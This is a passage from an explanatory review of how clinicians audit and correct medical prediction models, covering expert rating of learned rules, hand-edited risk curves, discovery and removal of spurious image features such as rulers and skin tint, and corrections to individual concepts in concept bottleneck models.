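Gennatas and colleagues trained a model on the records of 24,508 intensive care patients at one hospital, with 17 variables for each patient. Fifteen clinicians, each paid $100, rated all 126 rules the model had learned, taking about 41 minutes on average. Their ratings broadly matched the data. When the researchers sorted the rules into five groups by rating, the death rate rose steadily from the lowest group to the highest.

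The largest disagreements led the researchers to two faults in the data. One was in the coma scores. The clinicians had rated a very low score as dangerous, but some groups of patients with such scores died less often than the ratings implied. The database recorded the lowest possible score for patients with a breathing tube, whose responsiveness nobody could assess. Among patients recorded as scoring below 8, 28% of those without a tube died, compared with 19% of those with one. According to Gennatas and colleagues, research on this widely used database had mostly overlooked the problem.

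The second fault involved a measure of how well the lungs pass oxygen into the blood. The clinicians rated a high value as reassuring, which is physiologically sound, but in the data it was associated with higher risk. The value was missing for 54% of patients, and the researchers had filled the gaps with the average, 332.6. Two of the disputed rules applied only above thresholds slightly higher than that average, so these rules covered only patients with real measurements. Most patients with a real measurement had a breathing tube, and hardly any of the others did. Among patients above one of the thresholds, 13% of those with a tube died, compared with 4.6% of those without one. The model was using the oxygen measure largely as a sign that the patient was on a ventilator, which the dataset didn't record.

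In *Expert-augmented machine learning for predicting extubation readiness*, Digitale, Franzon and colleagues (2025) applied the method to children in intensive care. Their model predicts whether, 12 hours later, doctors will remove a child's breathing tube and not need to put it back within two days. Twenty-five clinicians, including nurses and respiratory therapists, rated 46 rules in a median of 20 minutes.

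This study divided each rule's gap by the full spread (the standard deviation), and this changed which rules looked worst. A rule about children on high levels of oxygen had a gap of only nine places but scored 31, because the clinicians agreed closely on it (a standard deviation of 0.29). A rule about children who had had a tube for at least two weeks had a gap of 18 places but scored 22, because the clinicians agreed less on it (a standard deviation of 0.82).

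The most disputed rule described children who had had the tube for just 12 hours and were slightly less sedated than average. The clinicians ranked their chances among the best, at 43rd of 46 counting up from the worst. In the training data their chances were the worst, because none of these cases ended in a successful removal 12 hours later. Digitale and colleagues suspect that the clinicians misread the 12 hours as a sign that the child was already fit to come off the ventilator. But the zero in the training data was misleading too, since the success rate for the same rule was 20% in other patients from the same unit and 40% in a second unit.

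The survey and the data also measured slightly different things. Survey respondents estimated the chance that removing the tube would succeed. In the data, a case counted as unsuccessful even if nobody had tried to remove the tube, so the model mostly learned when doctors chose to remove it. Some of the gaps may come from this difference rather than from a mistake on either side.

*Expert Augmented Prediction of Circulatory and Respiratory Instability* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that warns of dangerously low blood pressure or blood oxygen within the next three hours, using second-by-second vital signs from 1,702 intensive care patients in Guangzhou. The researchers extracted 3,198 rules from a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, and used LASSO to cut these to 389. Three clinicians then scored each rule from 1 (a poor match with clinical knowledge)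 to 3 (a strong match). The researchers dropped a rule if all three clinicians gave it a 1 and it was also in the least accurate third.

That left 180 rules. The two conditions cannot explain the whole cut, since a third of 389 is only about 130. The researchers also removed rules in which the same vital sign both rose and fell. A panel of 15 experts then reviewed each remaining rule alongside the cases that had triggered it and the preceding three hours of vital signs. The experts could change or add conditions, and they settled conflicts by majority vote. The researchers re-tuned the thresholds afterwards.

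The final rules have about nine conditions each, which is a lot to take in at a bedside. The system therefore translates the rules into nine plain patterns, such as a rising heart rate with falling blood pressure, and shows these as arrows beside the patient's traces. Clinicians can also open the full rule.

### Whether expert review improved the predictions

The three studies used different measures, but each tested its model on data from the original source and on other data. AUC in the table is the area under the ROC curve.

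| Study | What changed after expert review | Held-out data from the original source | Other data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gennatas and colleagues | The most disputed of 126 rules removed | Worse | Better |
| Digitale and colleagues | The three most disputed of 46 rules removed | AUC 0.817 before, 0.814 after | AUC 0.791 before, 0.799 after |
| Wang and colleagues | 389 rules cut to 180 and edited | F1 0.52 before, 0.56 after | F1 0.53, compared with 0.48 for the best-tuned random forest |

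Removing disputed rules understandably hurts a model slightly on its home data, because the fitting procedure chose those rules for predicting well there. A pattern that comes from miscoding is just as useful in held-out records with the same miscoding. Removing the rules should help when the coding or the patients change, and in the original study it did. Removing the most disputed rules improved predictions for the same patients after the database's maintainers had recoded the variables, and for new patients from the following four years. The reduced model also reached its best performance with about 400 training patients instead of 800. When the researchers both trained and tested on the recoded data, this advantage disappeared. But performance dropped when the researchers kept only the 53 least disputed rules.

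This makes λ hard to choose. If developers tune it on data that share the training set's quirks, the best value will be zero, and the clinicians' work will have no effect on the model. They need a separate dataset for tuning, ideally from another hospital. Digitale and colleagues didn't have one, so they reported several versions, and the 0.799 in the table is the best of seven. They concede that the gain is unlikely to matter clinically. The version that shrank disputed rules instead of removing them did not beat the original model by more than chance could explain. Both units also belonged to the same academic health system, which made this a fairly easy test of transfer.

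In the early-warning study, the gain from 0.52 to 0.56 combines the deletions, the experts' edits and the re-tuned thresholds. The comparison on outside data is with the random forest, so it doesn't separate the experts' contribution from the effect of turning the forest into a short list of rules. The final system's median warning came 20 minutes before the event, compared with 40 for the best-tuned forest, and it caught 1,045 of 2,529 events, compared with the forest's 1,109. Its higher F1 score came from fewer false alarms. Wang and colleagues think the experts' caution may explain this.

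The best-supported benefit of having clinicians rate rules is that it exposes faults in the data. The evidence that it also helps a model transfer to other data comes mainly from one hospital's database. Clinicians who only delete rules are unlikely to make the model more accurate on data from the same source as its training data.

### Redrawing a risk curve

A generalized additive model splits its prediction into curves instead of rules, and a clinician can redraw a curve by hand. *Interpretability, Then What?* presents GAM Changer, a tool for doing this in a web browser, and describes how two physicians on the research team used it.

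The height of each curve is in log-odds, so raising a curve by d multiplies a patient's odds by e to the power d. In the developers' pneumonia model, the age curve climbs from about −0.4 for patients in their 20s to 0.5 for those in their 90s. With everything else equal, the older patient's odds of dying are e^0.9, or about 2.5, times the younger patient's. The program gives each narrow band of ages one height, so the curve is a staircase, and an edit moves some of the steps. The user can join two points with a straight line, copy the height of a neighbouring step, or make a stretch rise throughout while changing it as little as possible. She can also set an effect to zero, which gives the affected patients average risk because each curve averages zero across the training patients. The asthma edit worked this way.

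The sepsis model was trained on the records of 26,564 children to predict which of them should get treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Its temperature curve was correctly U-shaped, since both fever and an abnormally low temperature are warning signs. But the curve had a peak at about 96°F. The physician saw no reason why 96°F should be more dangerous than 95°F and drew a straight line through the peak. The risk also dipped between 103°F and 104°F, perhaps because doctors had delayed treatment to see whether fever medicine would work. The physician flattened the dip so that these children wouldn't look healthier than they were. "Taking out unpredictable behaviors from a model to my mind is deeply safer," the physician said.

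The physician edited the breathing-rate curve more selectively, using the tool that removes dips with the smallest possible change. Above the normal range, faster breathing should mean a higher risk of sepsis. A straight line would have guaranteed that, but it would also have removed a plateau between 8 and 28 breaths a minute above normal, which the chosen tool kept. Many children in that range have asthma or bronchiolitis and probably don't need treatment for sepsis.

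The physician raised the predicted risk for low blood pressure even though the most extreme readings were probably measurement errors. Only 19 of 5,000 sampled children had readings more than 20 points below normal for their age. The physician preferred a false alarm to a missed case, and so also kept a suspicious jump in risk at very high readings.

In the pneumonia model, the predicted risk of death fell sharply after age 100, to about that of someone 30 years younger. There were few patients that old, and those who had lived that long may have been unusually hardy. Without strong evidence that such patients were at lower risk, the team raised their predicted risk to match that of slightly younger people. Overall accuracy fell by 0.0004, and the model now misclassified two more of the 28 affected patients in the sample as likely to die. *GAM Changer* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2021) reports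 that two less readable models were about as accurate and had the same drop after 100, but had no curve on which a doctor could easily see it.

Fixing one curve leaves similar problems in the others. In a talk on the pneumonia model, Caruana (2022) said that asthma, a history of chest pain, heart disease and an obstructed airway all lowered the predicted risk. If a hospital removed only the asthma effect, the model would still predict a lower risk for patients because they had an obstructed airway.

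Redrawing a small part of one curve barely changes overall accuracy, so users can't judge an edit by that measure. The tool therefore also shows accuracy for the affected patients alone and what else they have in common, such as the high share of women among those over 100. Like TEIRESIAS, it stores a reason for each change, and users can undo any edit. Its developers consider performance in real use the proper test and planned to monitor the edited sepsis model in a large hospital.

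### Editing rules taken from an image network

Researchers can also extract approximate rules from a neural network that reads images. Ngan, Phelan and colleagues (2023), in *Closing the Neural-Symbolic Cycle*, did this for a network that detects pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. The network's last image-processing layer has 512 filters, each of which responds to some visual pattern. The researchers counted a filter as "on" if its response to an X-ray was above that filter's average, and fitted a decision tree that predicts the network's answer from which filters are on. They used a second network, which located nine parts of the chest, to label many of the filters by region.

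The first tree used five filters. A clinician removed three (one matched no region and two matched the right collarbone) and added two for the left and right hilum. The tree's accuracy rose from 94.5% to 94.8% after the edit, compared with 96.2% for the network.

The edit did no harm on these images, but the figures show little else. The 94.8% is accuracy on the 400 training images. If the 94.5% is too, the difference is a single X-ray. One filter alone scored 91.8%, so swapping the others could make little difference. Ngan and colleagues had not yet tested the rules on new data, where a clinically sensible rule might prove useful. Nor had anyone shown that the collarbone filters were misleading, as a ruler in a skin photograph can be.

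The region labels also deserve some suspicion, since a clinician who selects filters by region depends on their accuracy. The researchers classed both the lower corners of the lungs and the collarbones as less relevant, although they note that effusions typically appear in the lower lungs. A model restricted to filters with those labels was right only 54.8% of the time, and the second network had particular trouble locating the corners.

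### When the surprising pattern is true

All these methods favour patterns that clinicians expect, and clinicians are sometimes wrong. In the original EAML study, Gennatas and colleagues attributed six of the 12 largest gaps to clinicians' misjudgement. The clinicians overestimated the danger of being over 80 for patients who were otherwise in fair condition, and underestimated the danger of high urea and bilirubin in the blood, both known risk factors. Only three of the 12 gaps clearly came from the faults in the data. The penalty shrinks true and false rules alike, and dividing by the spread makes this worse when the clinicians all share the same mistake.

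One reply is that a pattern can be true but unsuitable for a particular use. The asthma pattern is real as long as patients get prompt treatment, according to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a conference abstract. Caruana therefore considers the unedited pneumonia model correct for health insurers, who want to know what will happen under existing care, but thinks it needs repair before it guides treatment.

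Developers can also avoid deleting a rule just because it surprises people. In the early-warning study, the clinicians' scores could remove a rule only if it was inaccurate as well as implausible, so a surprising rule that predicted well would have stayed in the model. In the original EAML study, the most useful result of the disagreements was that they led researchers to go back and check the records. Tuning λ on another hospital's data would also offer some protection, since the clinicians' opinions would count for less if they made the predictions worse.

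The physicians who edited the sepsis model relied on a different argument, that missing a sick child is much worse than a false alarm. But GAM Changer's developers note that false alarms are the greater danger in prostate cancer screening, so the cautious edit there might be to lower a predicted risk.

Some edits have little to do with accuracy. Seven data scientists tried GAM Changer on a model that predicts whether people will repay a loan. The model gave lower scores to applicants with almost no debt, and five of the seven thought this made sense, since such people may have little experience of borrowing. Two of those five raised the scores anyway. One didn't want to punish people for having no debt, which may be a good policy but is a decision about fairness, not a correction. The other worried about how easy such changes were: "Anyone behind the model can just add whatever relationship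 they want."

The asthma edit is easy to defend because doctors could explain how the pattern arose. The peak at 96°F is a harder case because the physician just didn't know of any reason for it. The clinicians who overrated the danger of old age may have felt as sure as that physician did. When nobody can explain a surprising pattern, checking it against another hospital's records is safer than deleting it immediately.

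## How do experts find features a model should not use, and make it stop?

A physician can object to a peak in a temperature curve because the curve has a name and a scale, but the features inside an image classifier have neither. They form during training, and nobody decides beforehand what each will respond to. If a melanoma classifier has learned to react to rulers, someone has to discover this and describe it in terms a developer can act on. The developer then has to change the model so rulers no longer affect the diagnosis, which often takes more than deleting the feature.

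### Describing what flips the answer

An expert can learn a lot about an image classifier without looking inside it, by seeing which changes to an image alter its output. In 2023, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, audited five skin-cancer classifiers this way: two smartphone apps, two academic models, and a smaller rebuild of the model that won a 2020 competition. For each classifier, they trained a second network, called a generator, to redraw each photograph in two versions, one that the classifier labeled benign and one that it labeled malignant. These redrawn images are called counterfactuals.

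The generator was trained to produce images that looked real, received the intended score from the classifier, and kept enough information for the generator to reconstruct the original. Another network checked realism by trying to tell the redrawn images from real ones. In an older version of the technique, that network compared each redrawn image with real images that had received a similar score. This could push the generator to add typical differences between benign and malignant lesions even if the classifier did not use them. DeGrave and colleagues instead compared the redrawn images with real images of every kind, so a difference between the two versions of an image is better evidence that the classifier responds to it.

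Two dermatologists, each with six years of experience, then compared the versions. The set contained 92 ordinary photographs and 100 dermatoscope images, each redrawn for each of the five classifiers, giving 960 pairs. The dermatologists didn't know which classifier a pair came from or which version the classifier had called malignant. For the first 100 pairs, they described the differences in their own words. The researchers then merged descriptions that meant the same thing, such as "skin lines more prominent" and "more skin lines", into a menu for the remaining pairs. The dermatologists could still type something new. Twenty pairs took about half an hour, so the full set would take one person about 24 hours.

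The most common difference was darker pigmentation of the lesion, which dermatologists also treat as a warning sign. But the classifiers also responded to the surrounding skin, including its hair, brown spots and pinkness. For one classifier, the dermatologists noted a pinker background in up to 42% of the dermatoscope pairs. To check this, the researchers tinted 20,260 images by formula and ran the classifiers again. A pinker tint lowered one classifier's melanoma score by up to 0.17 and raised another's. Most other features can't be tested as cleanly because no existing tool can reliably add, for example, an atypical pigment network without changing anything else.

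The dermatologists could describe a feature without being sure whether a classifier should use it. Responding to lighting is almost certainly a fault. But brown spots can be a sign of sun exposure, which raises the risk of melanoma, and hair can show which part of the body is in the picture. Darker background skin was the second most common difference in the ordinary photographs, and it was consistently linked to a malignant prediction. The generator may change skin tone and lighting together, so it is unclear from the audit which of them the classifiers responded to. Either would be worrying, since cameras often reproduce dark skin less accurately.

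The method also depends on what people notice. Both dermatologists could miss a subtle change that has a large effect on the classifier, so how often they describe a feature is only a rough guide to how much it matters. The audit could also miss features that were rare in the 192 original images.

### Comparing neurons with a clinical checklist

SemanticLens, a tool that Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, describe, examines the inside of the network. For each neuron, it collects the image patches that activate the neuron most strongly. It passes these to a second model that places pictures and phrases in the same numerical space, where a picture of a ruler lands near the word "ruler". The average position of the patches represents the neuron, and the tool compares it with a phrase:

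match = similarity(neuron, phrase) − similarity(neuron, empty phrase)

The researchers applied this to a network that separates melanomas from other skin lesions. They wrote phrases for the ABCDE rule, a common guide to melanoma (asymmetry, border, colour, diameter and evolution), and for artefacts that earlier papers had reported. Some neurons matched legitimate signs such as "blue-white veil", but others matched rulers, blue plasters and reddened skin. The network relied heavily on the plasters and red skin as evidence against melanoma, while rulers counted slightly more for melanoma than against it.

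The researchers drew up both lists themselves, and a dermatologist might have sorted the phrases differently. They treated red skin as spurious, but DeGrave and colleagues note that earlier research has linked redness around a lesion both to melanoma and to some harmless look-alikes. A checklist also covers only what its writers thought of, so someone still has to look at the patches for neurons that match nothing on the list. In a general image classifier, three unmatched neurons that contributed to the answer "ox" responded to Indian people, palm trees and watermarks.

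### Naming the features of a sparse autoencoder

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to name. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them. It is a small network that rewrites a model's internal numbers, x, as a longer list of features, f, and then reconstructs x from that list:

f = σ(Wx + b), x̂ = Vf + d

W, V, b and d are numbers that the autoencoder learns, and σ sets most features to zero. Training makes the reconstruction x̂ as close to x as possible while allowing only a few features to be active at once. Researchers hope that each feature will then correspond to one recognizable thing, a property called monosemanticity. Even if it does, the autoencoder supplies only a number, so someone has to study the inputs that activate the feature and name it.

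*Histoscope* is a tool for inspecting such features in models that read tissue slides. In a blinded study of features from colorectal tissue, two pathologists judged 82% of the panels of example images to be monosemantic, meaning that the images in a panel shared a single theme. They confirmed all 50 features that the tool had labelled monosemantic. This is encouraging, but recognizing that images share a theme is easier than naming it, and deciding whether a diagnosis should depend on it is harder still.

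The number of features also makes expert labelling slow. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues, 2025) extracted 16,384 features from MAIRA-2, a model that drafts chest X-ray reports. At a minute per feature, a radiologist would need about 273 hours to label them all. The researchers had the language model GPT-4o write the labels instead. To test each label, they had a language model use it to predict whether new samples would activate the feature, and scored the predictions with F1. Only 288 labels (1.8%) scored above 0.75, while 7,500 (46%) scored below 0.5, the level expected from guessing.

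Those results don't show how many features a radiologist could have named. GPT-4o was given only the text that went with the X-rays, because the researchers doubted that it could interpret the images reliably. It would have had trouble naming features for things that were visible in the X-rays but not mentioned in the reports, which may include many artefacts. Some of the best labels described the reports' style, such as the use of the word "however".

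*Transferable Named Sparse Features for Morphology-based Gleason Grading* (Zafeiriou, Kallipolitis and Maglogiannis, 2026) used existing expert markings to name features. The prostate images came from the soft-label study of Gleason grading, in which three pathologists had outlined tissue patterns on each image. The autoencoder had 2,048 features, with about 48 active at any one spot. The researchers trained it further to predict how many of the three pathologists had marked each pattern at each spot, with a penalty for using many features. This gave names to 69 features, including 24 for cribriform glands, a pattern linked to worse outcomes. The part of the system that grades the cancer also uses the other 1,979 features, which remained unnamed.

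This approach can find only patterns that pathologists have already outlined, so it wouldn't by itself reveal a dependence on the scanner. *Sparse concept attribution for histomorphological hypothesis generation from whole-slide classifiers* (Lazard, Bouzid and colleagues, 2026) presents SCOPE, a method designed so that pathologists don't have to name the features themselves. SCOPE has the same problem, because it describes what a slide classifier uses in terms of 989 words and phrases for tissue, which software took from the captions of teaching videos. A language model turns the strongest terms into a short explanation. On tasks where the correct explanation was known, these explanations had an F1 score of 0.50, compared with 0.09 for randomly chosen terms. Another language model scored them, and its scores correlated at 0.87 with a pathologist's review of a subset.

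These studies report rates of coherent panels, usable machine labels and matches with known patterns, but not how often clinicians can identify an unlabelled feature.

### Penalizing a wrong reason

Once an expert has found a bad feature, the simplest correction is to tell the model its answer was wrong, but this doesn't help when the answer was right for the wrong reason. In explanatory interactive learning, the expert corrects the reason as well. *Leveraging explanations in interactive machine learning* (Teso, Alkan and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea to EluciDebug, a program that sorts email into work and personal messages. It shows users which words it relies on and lets them raise or lower each word's weight.

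An image network has no separate weight for rulers. One solution is a method by Ross and colleagues called "right for the right reasons", which adds a penalty to the training objective. The expert marks the part of an image that should not matter, and the computer minimizes:

loss = prediction error + λ × Σ (mask × gradient)²

The sum covers every pixel, and the mask is 1 where the expert marked the image and 0 elsewhere. The gradient measures how much the model's output (the sum of the log-probabilities of the possible answers) would change if a pixel changed slightly. If the gradient at a marked ruler pixel is 0.3, that pixel adds 0.3², or 0.09, to the sum. Training can reduce the penalty by making the output less sensitive to the ruler. Pixels outside the mask add nothing, so the penalty doesn't discourage the model from using features the expert didn't mark. As with the clinicians' ratings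 of rules, λ sets the weight of the penalty relative to accuracy on the training data.

Another method in the survey, CAIPI, changes the training data instead of the objective. It adds copies of the image with the marked region altered and the correct answer unchanged, so the region no longer helps predict that answer.

A mask can mark a ruler in the corner of a photograph, but it can't isolate a pink tint that also covers the lesion, and masking the lesion would penalize features the model should use. Some methods penalize named concepts instead of pixels, so an expert can object to "pink tint" wherever it occurs, provided the model has a concept for it.

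Teso and colleagues also list principles for collecting such feedback. Users should be able to reverse a change easily and see its effect. The system should always act on what they say, because people stop giving feedback that seems to be ignored. When the survey appeared, no general method met all of its principles.

### Training a model to share a clinician's priorities

An expert can also say which concepts should matter before anyone finds a bad one. In *Integrating Clinical Knowledge into Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024), Pang, Ke and colleagues asked a pathologist to do this for white blood cells. She looked at ten images of each of five cell types and rated the importance of 11 concepts for each type as high, medium or low. For instance, she rated granule colour as highly important for recognizing an eosinophil, a cell with red granules.

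The researchers measured a concept's effect on the model by removing it:

effect = |probability with all concepts − probability without this one|

They then trained the model to minimize:

usual error + λ × (Σ (1 − effect) for high-priority concepts + Σ effect for low-priority concepts)

On images from the same source as the training data, the models scored above 99% on F1 with or without the pathologist's priorities. The priorities helped on images with different stains and microscopes. One design's score rose from 66.3% to 70.5% on one outside dataset and from 54.5% to 58.4% on another. Average scores on both datasets also rose with the five other designs tested, though the margins of error were often wide. The researchers also tried random priorities, to check whether the extra training term was helping merely by disrupting the model. These gave 67.4% and 52.7%, so the pathologist's choices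 seem to have mattered.

The method also improved scores on skin images from an outside hospital, but there the researchers took the priorities from the discussion in the SkinCon paper instead of asking a dermatologist. The formula is stricter than a clinician would be. If two concepts have high priority, the penalty is lowest when removing either one takes the probability from 1 to 0, but a pathologist who couldn't make out the granules' colour might still recognize the cell from its other features.

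### What happens when developers delete a feature

Deleting a bad feature, often called pruning, is quick and easy to reverse. In a concept bottleneck model, a developer can set the concept's weight to zero. Dreyer and colleagues pruned 40 of the 512 neurons in the second-to-last layer of their melanoma network because they matched artefacts. They also tried removing training images that contained artefacts, pasting artefacts onto others at random, and then retraining the network. Pruning and retraining each slightly improved accuracy on clean images.

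The researchers then added rulers, plasters and a red tint to clean test images. The pruned network was almost as sensitive to them as it had been before pruning, and the red tint still cut its accuracy on lesions other than melanoma by more than 20%. Only retraining made the network much less sensitive. The remaining 472 neurons presumably still carried much of the information about redness, though none had matched the phrase for it closely enough to be removed.

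*Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2025) gives two reasons why deleting a concept can fail on its own. The remaining concepts may partly encode the deleted one, and a model that relied heavily on the deleted concept may have learned little else. Ordinary retraining doesn't necessarily help, because the same shortcut still works on the training images. Their method, CBDebug, uses the expert's objection to change which training images count.

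They demonstrate it on a set of bird photographs in which most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land. A user reads the model's list of concepts and flags those that shouldn't matter, such as "beach". CBDebug then scores every training image for the flagged concepts, so the user doesn't have to label any images. Next, it makes a copy of the data in which it shuffles the bird types at random, which breaks the link between bird and background. A small classifier learns to estimate the probability η that a given combination of concept scores and bird type came from the shuffled copy. Each image gets the weight:

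weight = η ÷ (1 − η)

Images with unusual combinations get high weights. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird over land, and in one user's session their average weight was 7.1, compared with 0.6 for the 1,057 images of waterbirds over water. Finally, CBDebug mixes pictures of flagged concepts, such as bamboo, into some of the low-weight images, such as those of waterbirds over water, and retrains the model on the result.

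### Feedback from people and from a language model

Average accuracy can hide a shortcut that works for most images, so Enouen and Galhotra report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever group the model handles worst, such as waterbirds over land. They tested two kinds of concept model, the post-hoc CBM, whose concepts are words, and PIP-Net, whose concepts are typical image patches. Six computer science graduate students flagged concepts in both, and the language model GPT-3.5-turbo also flagged concepts in the post-hoc CBM. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent.

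| Task and model | Who flagged concepts | Original | Deletion only | Deletion and ordinary retraining | CBDebug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, post-hoc CBM | Students | 25.8 | 13.9 | 33.2 | 51.9 |
| Birds, post-hoc CBM | GPT-3.5-turbo | 25.8 | 2.5 | 38.0 | 58.3 |
| Cats and dogs, post-hoc CBM | Students | 84.5 | 73.9 | 84.4 | 89.3 |
| Cats and dogs, post-hoc CBM | GPT-3.5-turbo | 84.5 | 79.6 | 83.0 | 87.5 |
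| Birds, PIP-Net | Students | 71.9 | 74.4 | 72.5 | 79.4 |
| Cats and dogs, PIP-Net | Students | 52.4 | 55.0 | 53.3 | 57.3 |
| Hair colour, post-hoc CBM | GPT-3.5-turbo | 8.7 | 6.5 | 22.2 | 51.3 |

Deletion alone made the word-based model worse on every task in the table. That model used only about 10 to 30 concepts, so few were left to base its predictions on. PIP-Net used 100 to 200, and deletion improved it slightly.

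CBDebug beat the original model in every row, but on the birds, the word-based model did even better with the new weights alone, without the mixed pictures (55.6% with the students' feedback and 61.9% with GPT-3.5's). The bird results also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of about 16 points for the students' sessions. On hair colour, average accuracy fell from 76.2% to 68.7% as the worst group improved.

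Neither source of feedback was clearly better. GPT-3.5's flags led to a higher score on the birds and the students' flags led to a higher score on the cats and dogs, but neither difference is clearly larger than the variation between runs. GPT-3.5 flagged more concepts on average than the students did. The students often disagreed about the word-based model, with average agreement of 51% on the birds and 45% on the cats and dogs, but retraining still helped.

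The comparison can't show whether a language model could replace a clinician, because recognizing that a beach isn't part of a bird takes no special training and none of the students took part as a bird expert. GPT-3.5 was prompted to flag anything that wasn't a physical attribute of the object and might only occur alongside it. By that standard, hair near a mole is spurious, but a dermatologist might want to keep it as a clue to the body site. Enouen and Galhotra note that an expert may choose to keep a "spurious" concept that works well in practice.

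The paper's one medical test of CBDebug was designed to expose shortcuts and used skin images with artefacts such as rulers, ink and gel bubbles. Only GPT-3.5 gave feedback. CBDebug raised the model's area under the ROC curve from 0.39, which is worse than chance, to 0.58, which is only slightly better.

### Keeping objections for the next model

An objection is more useful if developers can reapply it whenever they retrain the model. ProtoPDebug, an earlier method that Enouen and Galhotra used for comparison, keeps a "forget set" of image patches that users have rejected. During retraining, it penalizes the model if its concepts respond to any of them. In Enouen and Galhotra's tests with PIP-Net, this made almost no difference to worst-group accuracy, which fell from 71.9% to 71.6% on the birds and stayed at 52.4% on the cats and dogs.

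Still, storing images makes more sense than storing a list of bad feature numbers. Zafeiriou and colleagues cite research in which sparse autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points found different features. An instruction to delete feature 1,200 may therefore not work for the next autoencoder. But when the researchers trained new autoencoders and matched them to the same pathologists' outlines, the new autoencoders' maps of five of the six tissue patterns were about as accurate as before.

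### Checking for a substitute

A model can stop using a flagged feature and start using another that serves the same purpose. After users removed background concepts from the bird model, ordinary retraining replaced "forest" and "tree" with "bamboo" among the top concepts for landbirds. In the cat and dog data, where the animals' surroundings differed, "bedroom" replaced "bookcase" and was an equally good sign that a photograph was taken indoors. An expert who checked only that "bookcase" was gone would think the problem was fixed.

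Rereading the concept list catches obvious substitutes for a removed concept. After CBDebug, the top concepts for both kinds of bird were all parts or colours of birds. The list for dark hair was less convincing because, although "male face" had gone, the top five still included "granite", "mirror" and "house". Reading only the top concepts can also miss a shortcut spread thinly over many lower-ranked ones.

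Testing the model's behaviour is therefore safer, but each test has a limitation. Measuring worst-group accuracy requires images where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, labelled as such. Pasting in rulers or tinting the skin works only if someone can imitate the artefact realistically. Testing on another hospital's images avoids both requirements, but an improvement there doesn't show which feature the model stopped using.

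Researchers can also remove a set of features and see how much the predictions change. Zafeiriou and colleagues set the named features for each cancer pattern to zero, which eliminated between 49% and 98% of the predictions of that pattern. Removing any group of features might disrupt a network, so they compared each result with 20 random removals of equally active unnamed features. Removing the named features always had the largest effect. Where the drop was only 49%, unnamed features must have supported the remaining predictions. If the named features had been artefacts, deleting them would have left much of the problem in place.

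For some artefacts, developers can search for substitutes without an expert. EXPOSE, a method by Witte and colleagues (summarized by Zafeiriou and colleagues), predicts whether prostate cancer will return. It first finds and suppresses sparse features associated with how a slide was prepared or scanned. This works because the origin of each slide is on record, but nobody keeps a similar record of how pink the skin looked or how much hair surrounded a mole. For features like these, a stronger check would be to generate new counterfactual pairs from the repaired model and have dermatologists describe them blind, as in the original audit of the five skin classifiers. Neither the melanoma network's developers nor the CBDebug team did this.

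## What happens when an expert corrects one concept in one case?

Deleting or penalizing a feature changes the model for every future patient. A clinician treating one patient usually wants only to overrule the model on one finding and see what happens to the diagnosis. In a concept bottleneck model, she does this by editing the list of concepts and rerunning only f, the second half of the model.

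### The arithmetic of a correction

Suppose a simple melanoma model looks for grey patterns (a), white lines (b) and unusual blood vessels (c), and combines them like this:

score = −3 + 2a + 2.5b + c

probability of melanoma = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−score))

For one photograph, the model estimates a = 0.9, b = 0.2 and c = 0.5. The score is −3 + 1.8 + 0.5 + 0.5 = −0.2, which gives a probability of 0.45. The clinician can see white lines, so she sets b to 1. The score becomes 1.8 and the probability 0.86. With a cut-off of 0.5, the diagnosis changes from harmless to melanoma.

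The score rose by the concept's weight times the size of the correction, 2.5 × 0.8 = 2. A correction therefore changes the score most when the concept has a large weight and the model was far off. Raising a from 0.9 to 1 would add only 0.2 to the score and bring the probability to 0.50. The change in probability also depends on the starting score. If the score had already been 3, adding 2 would have moved the probability only from 0.95 to 0.99.

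Even agreeing with the model can change the result. If the clinician sees no white lines, she sets b to 0. The model's value of 0.2 already meant that the lines were probably absent, but it added half a point to the score, so removing it lowers the probability from 0.45 to 0.33. If she is instead 80% sure that the lines are there, she could enter 0.8 rather than 1, which gives a probability of 0.79.

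In this model, a given correction always moves the score by the same amount. When f is a neural network, as in the knee model, the effect of one correction can depend on all the other concepts, and even an accurate correction sometimes makes the decision worse. The correction also does not change g, so the model may miss the same white lines in the next patient.

### Choosing which concept to ask about

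The standard bird dataset has 112 concepts, and no clinician would check that many for each patient. *ReCAP* describes an earlier method, Interactive CBMs, that ranks concepts by the model's uncertainty, the improvement it expects from an answer, and the cost of asking. In the melanoma example, uncertainty alone would pick the blood vessels, because 0.5 is as unsure as the model can be. A simple rule that also takes account of influence and cost works like this:

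1. For each concept, calculate the probability of melanoma if the clinician answers "present" and if she answers "absent".
2. Measure how far each result is from the current 0.45.
3. Average the two distances, weighting each by how likely the model thinks that answer is.
4. Divide by the cost of asking, and ask about the concept with the highest result.

| Concept | Model's estimate | Melanoma if present | Melanoma if absent | Expected shift |
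|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey patterns (a) | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| White lines (b) | 0.2 | 0.86 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| Blood vessels (c) | 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.12 |

If all three take equally long to check, the rule selects white lines first. If white lines take twice as long to check as blood vessels, their result falls to 0.09 and the rule selects blood vessels first.

This rule is weak because it relies on the same estimates the clinician is supposed to check. If the model's estimate for white lines had been 0.01 instead of 0.2, their expected shift would be about 0.01 and the rule would rank them last for checking. So it tends to miss confident mistakes, where a correction would help most.

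*Classification with Conceptual Safeguards* (2024) also uses the model's uncertainty to direct human attention. Its method carries the uncertainty about each concept through to the decision and flags important concepts for review. It aims to automate as many cases as possible without making the system less safe. In the melanoma example, the single figure of 0.45 summarizes possible answers from 0.05, if none of the three findings is present, to 0.92, if all are.

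### How ReCAP picks its next question

ReCAP chooses concepts one at a time and stops when it has enough information for a diagnosis. It gets each concept's value from the model's own concept predictor, not from a clinician, but the selection rule could in principle work with either.

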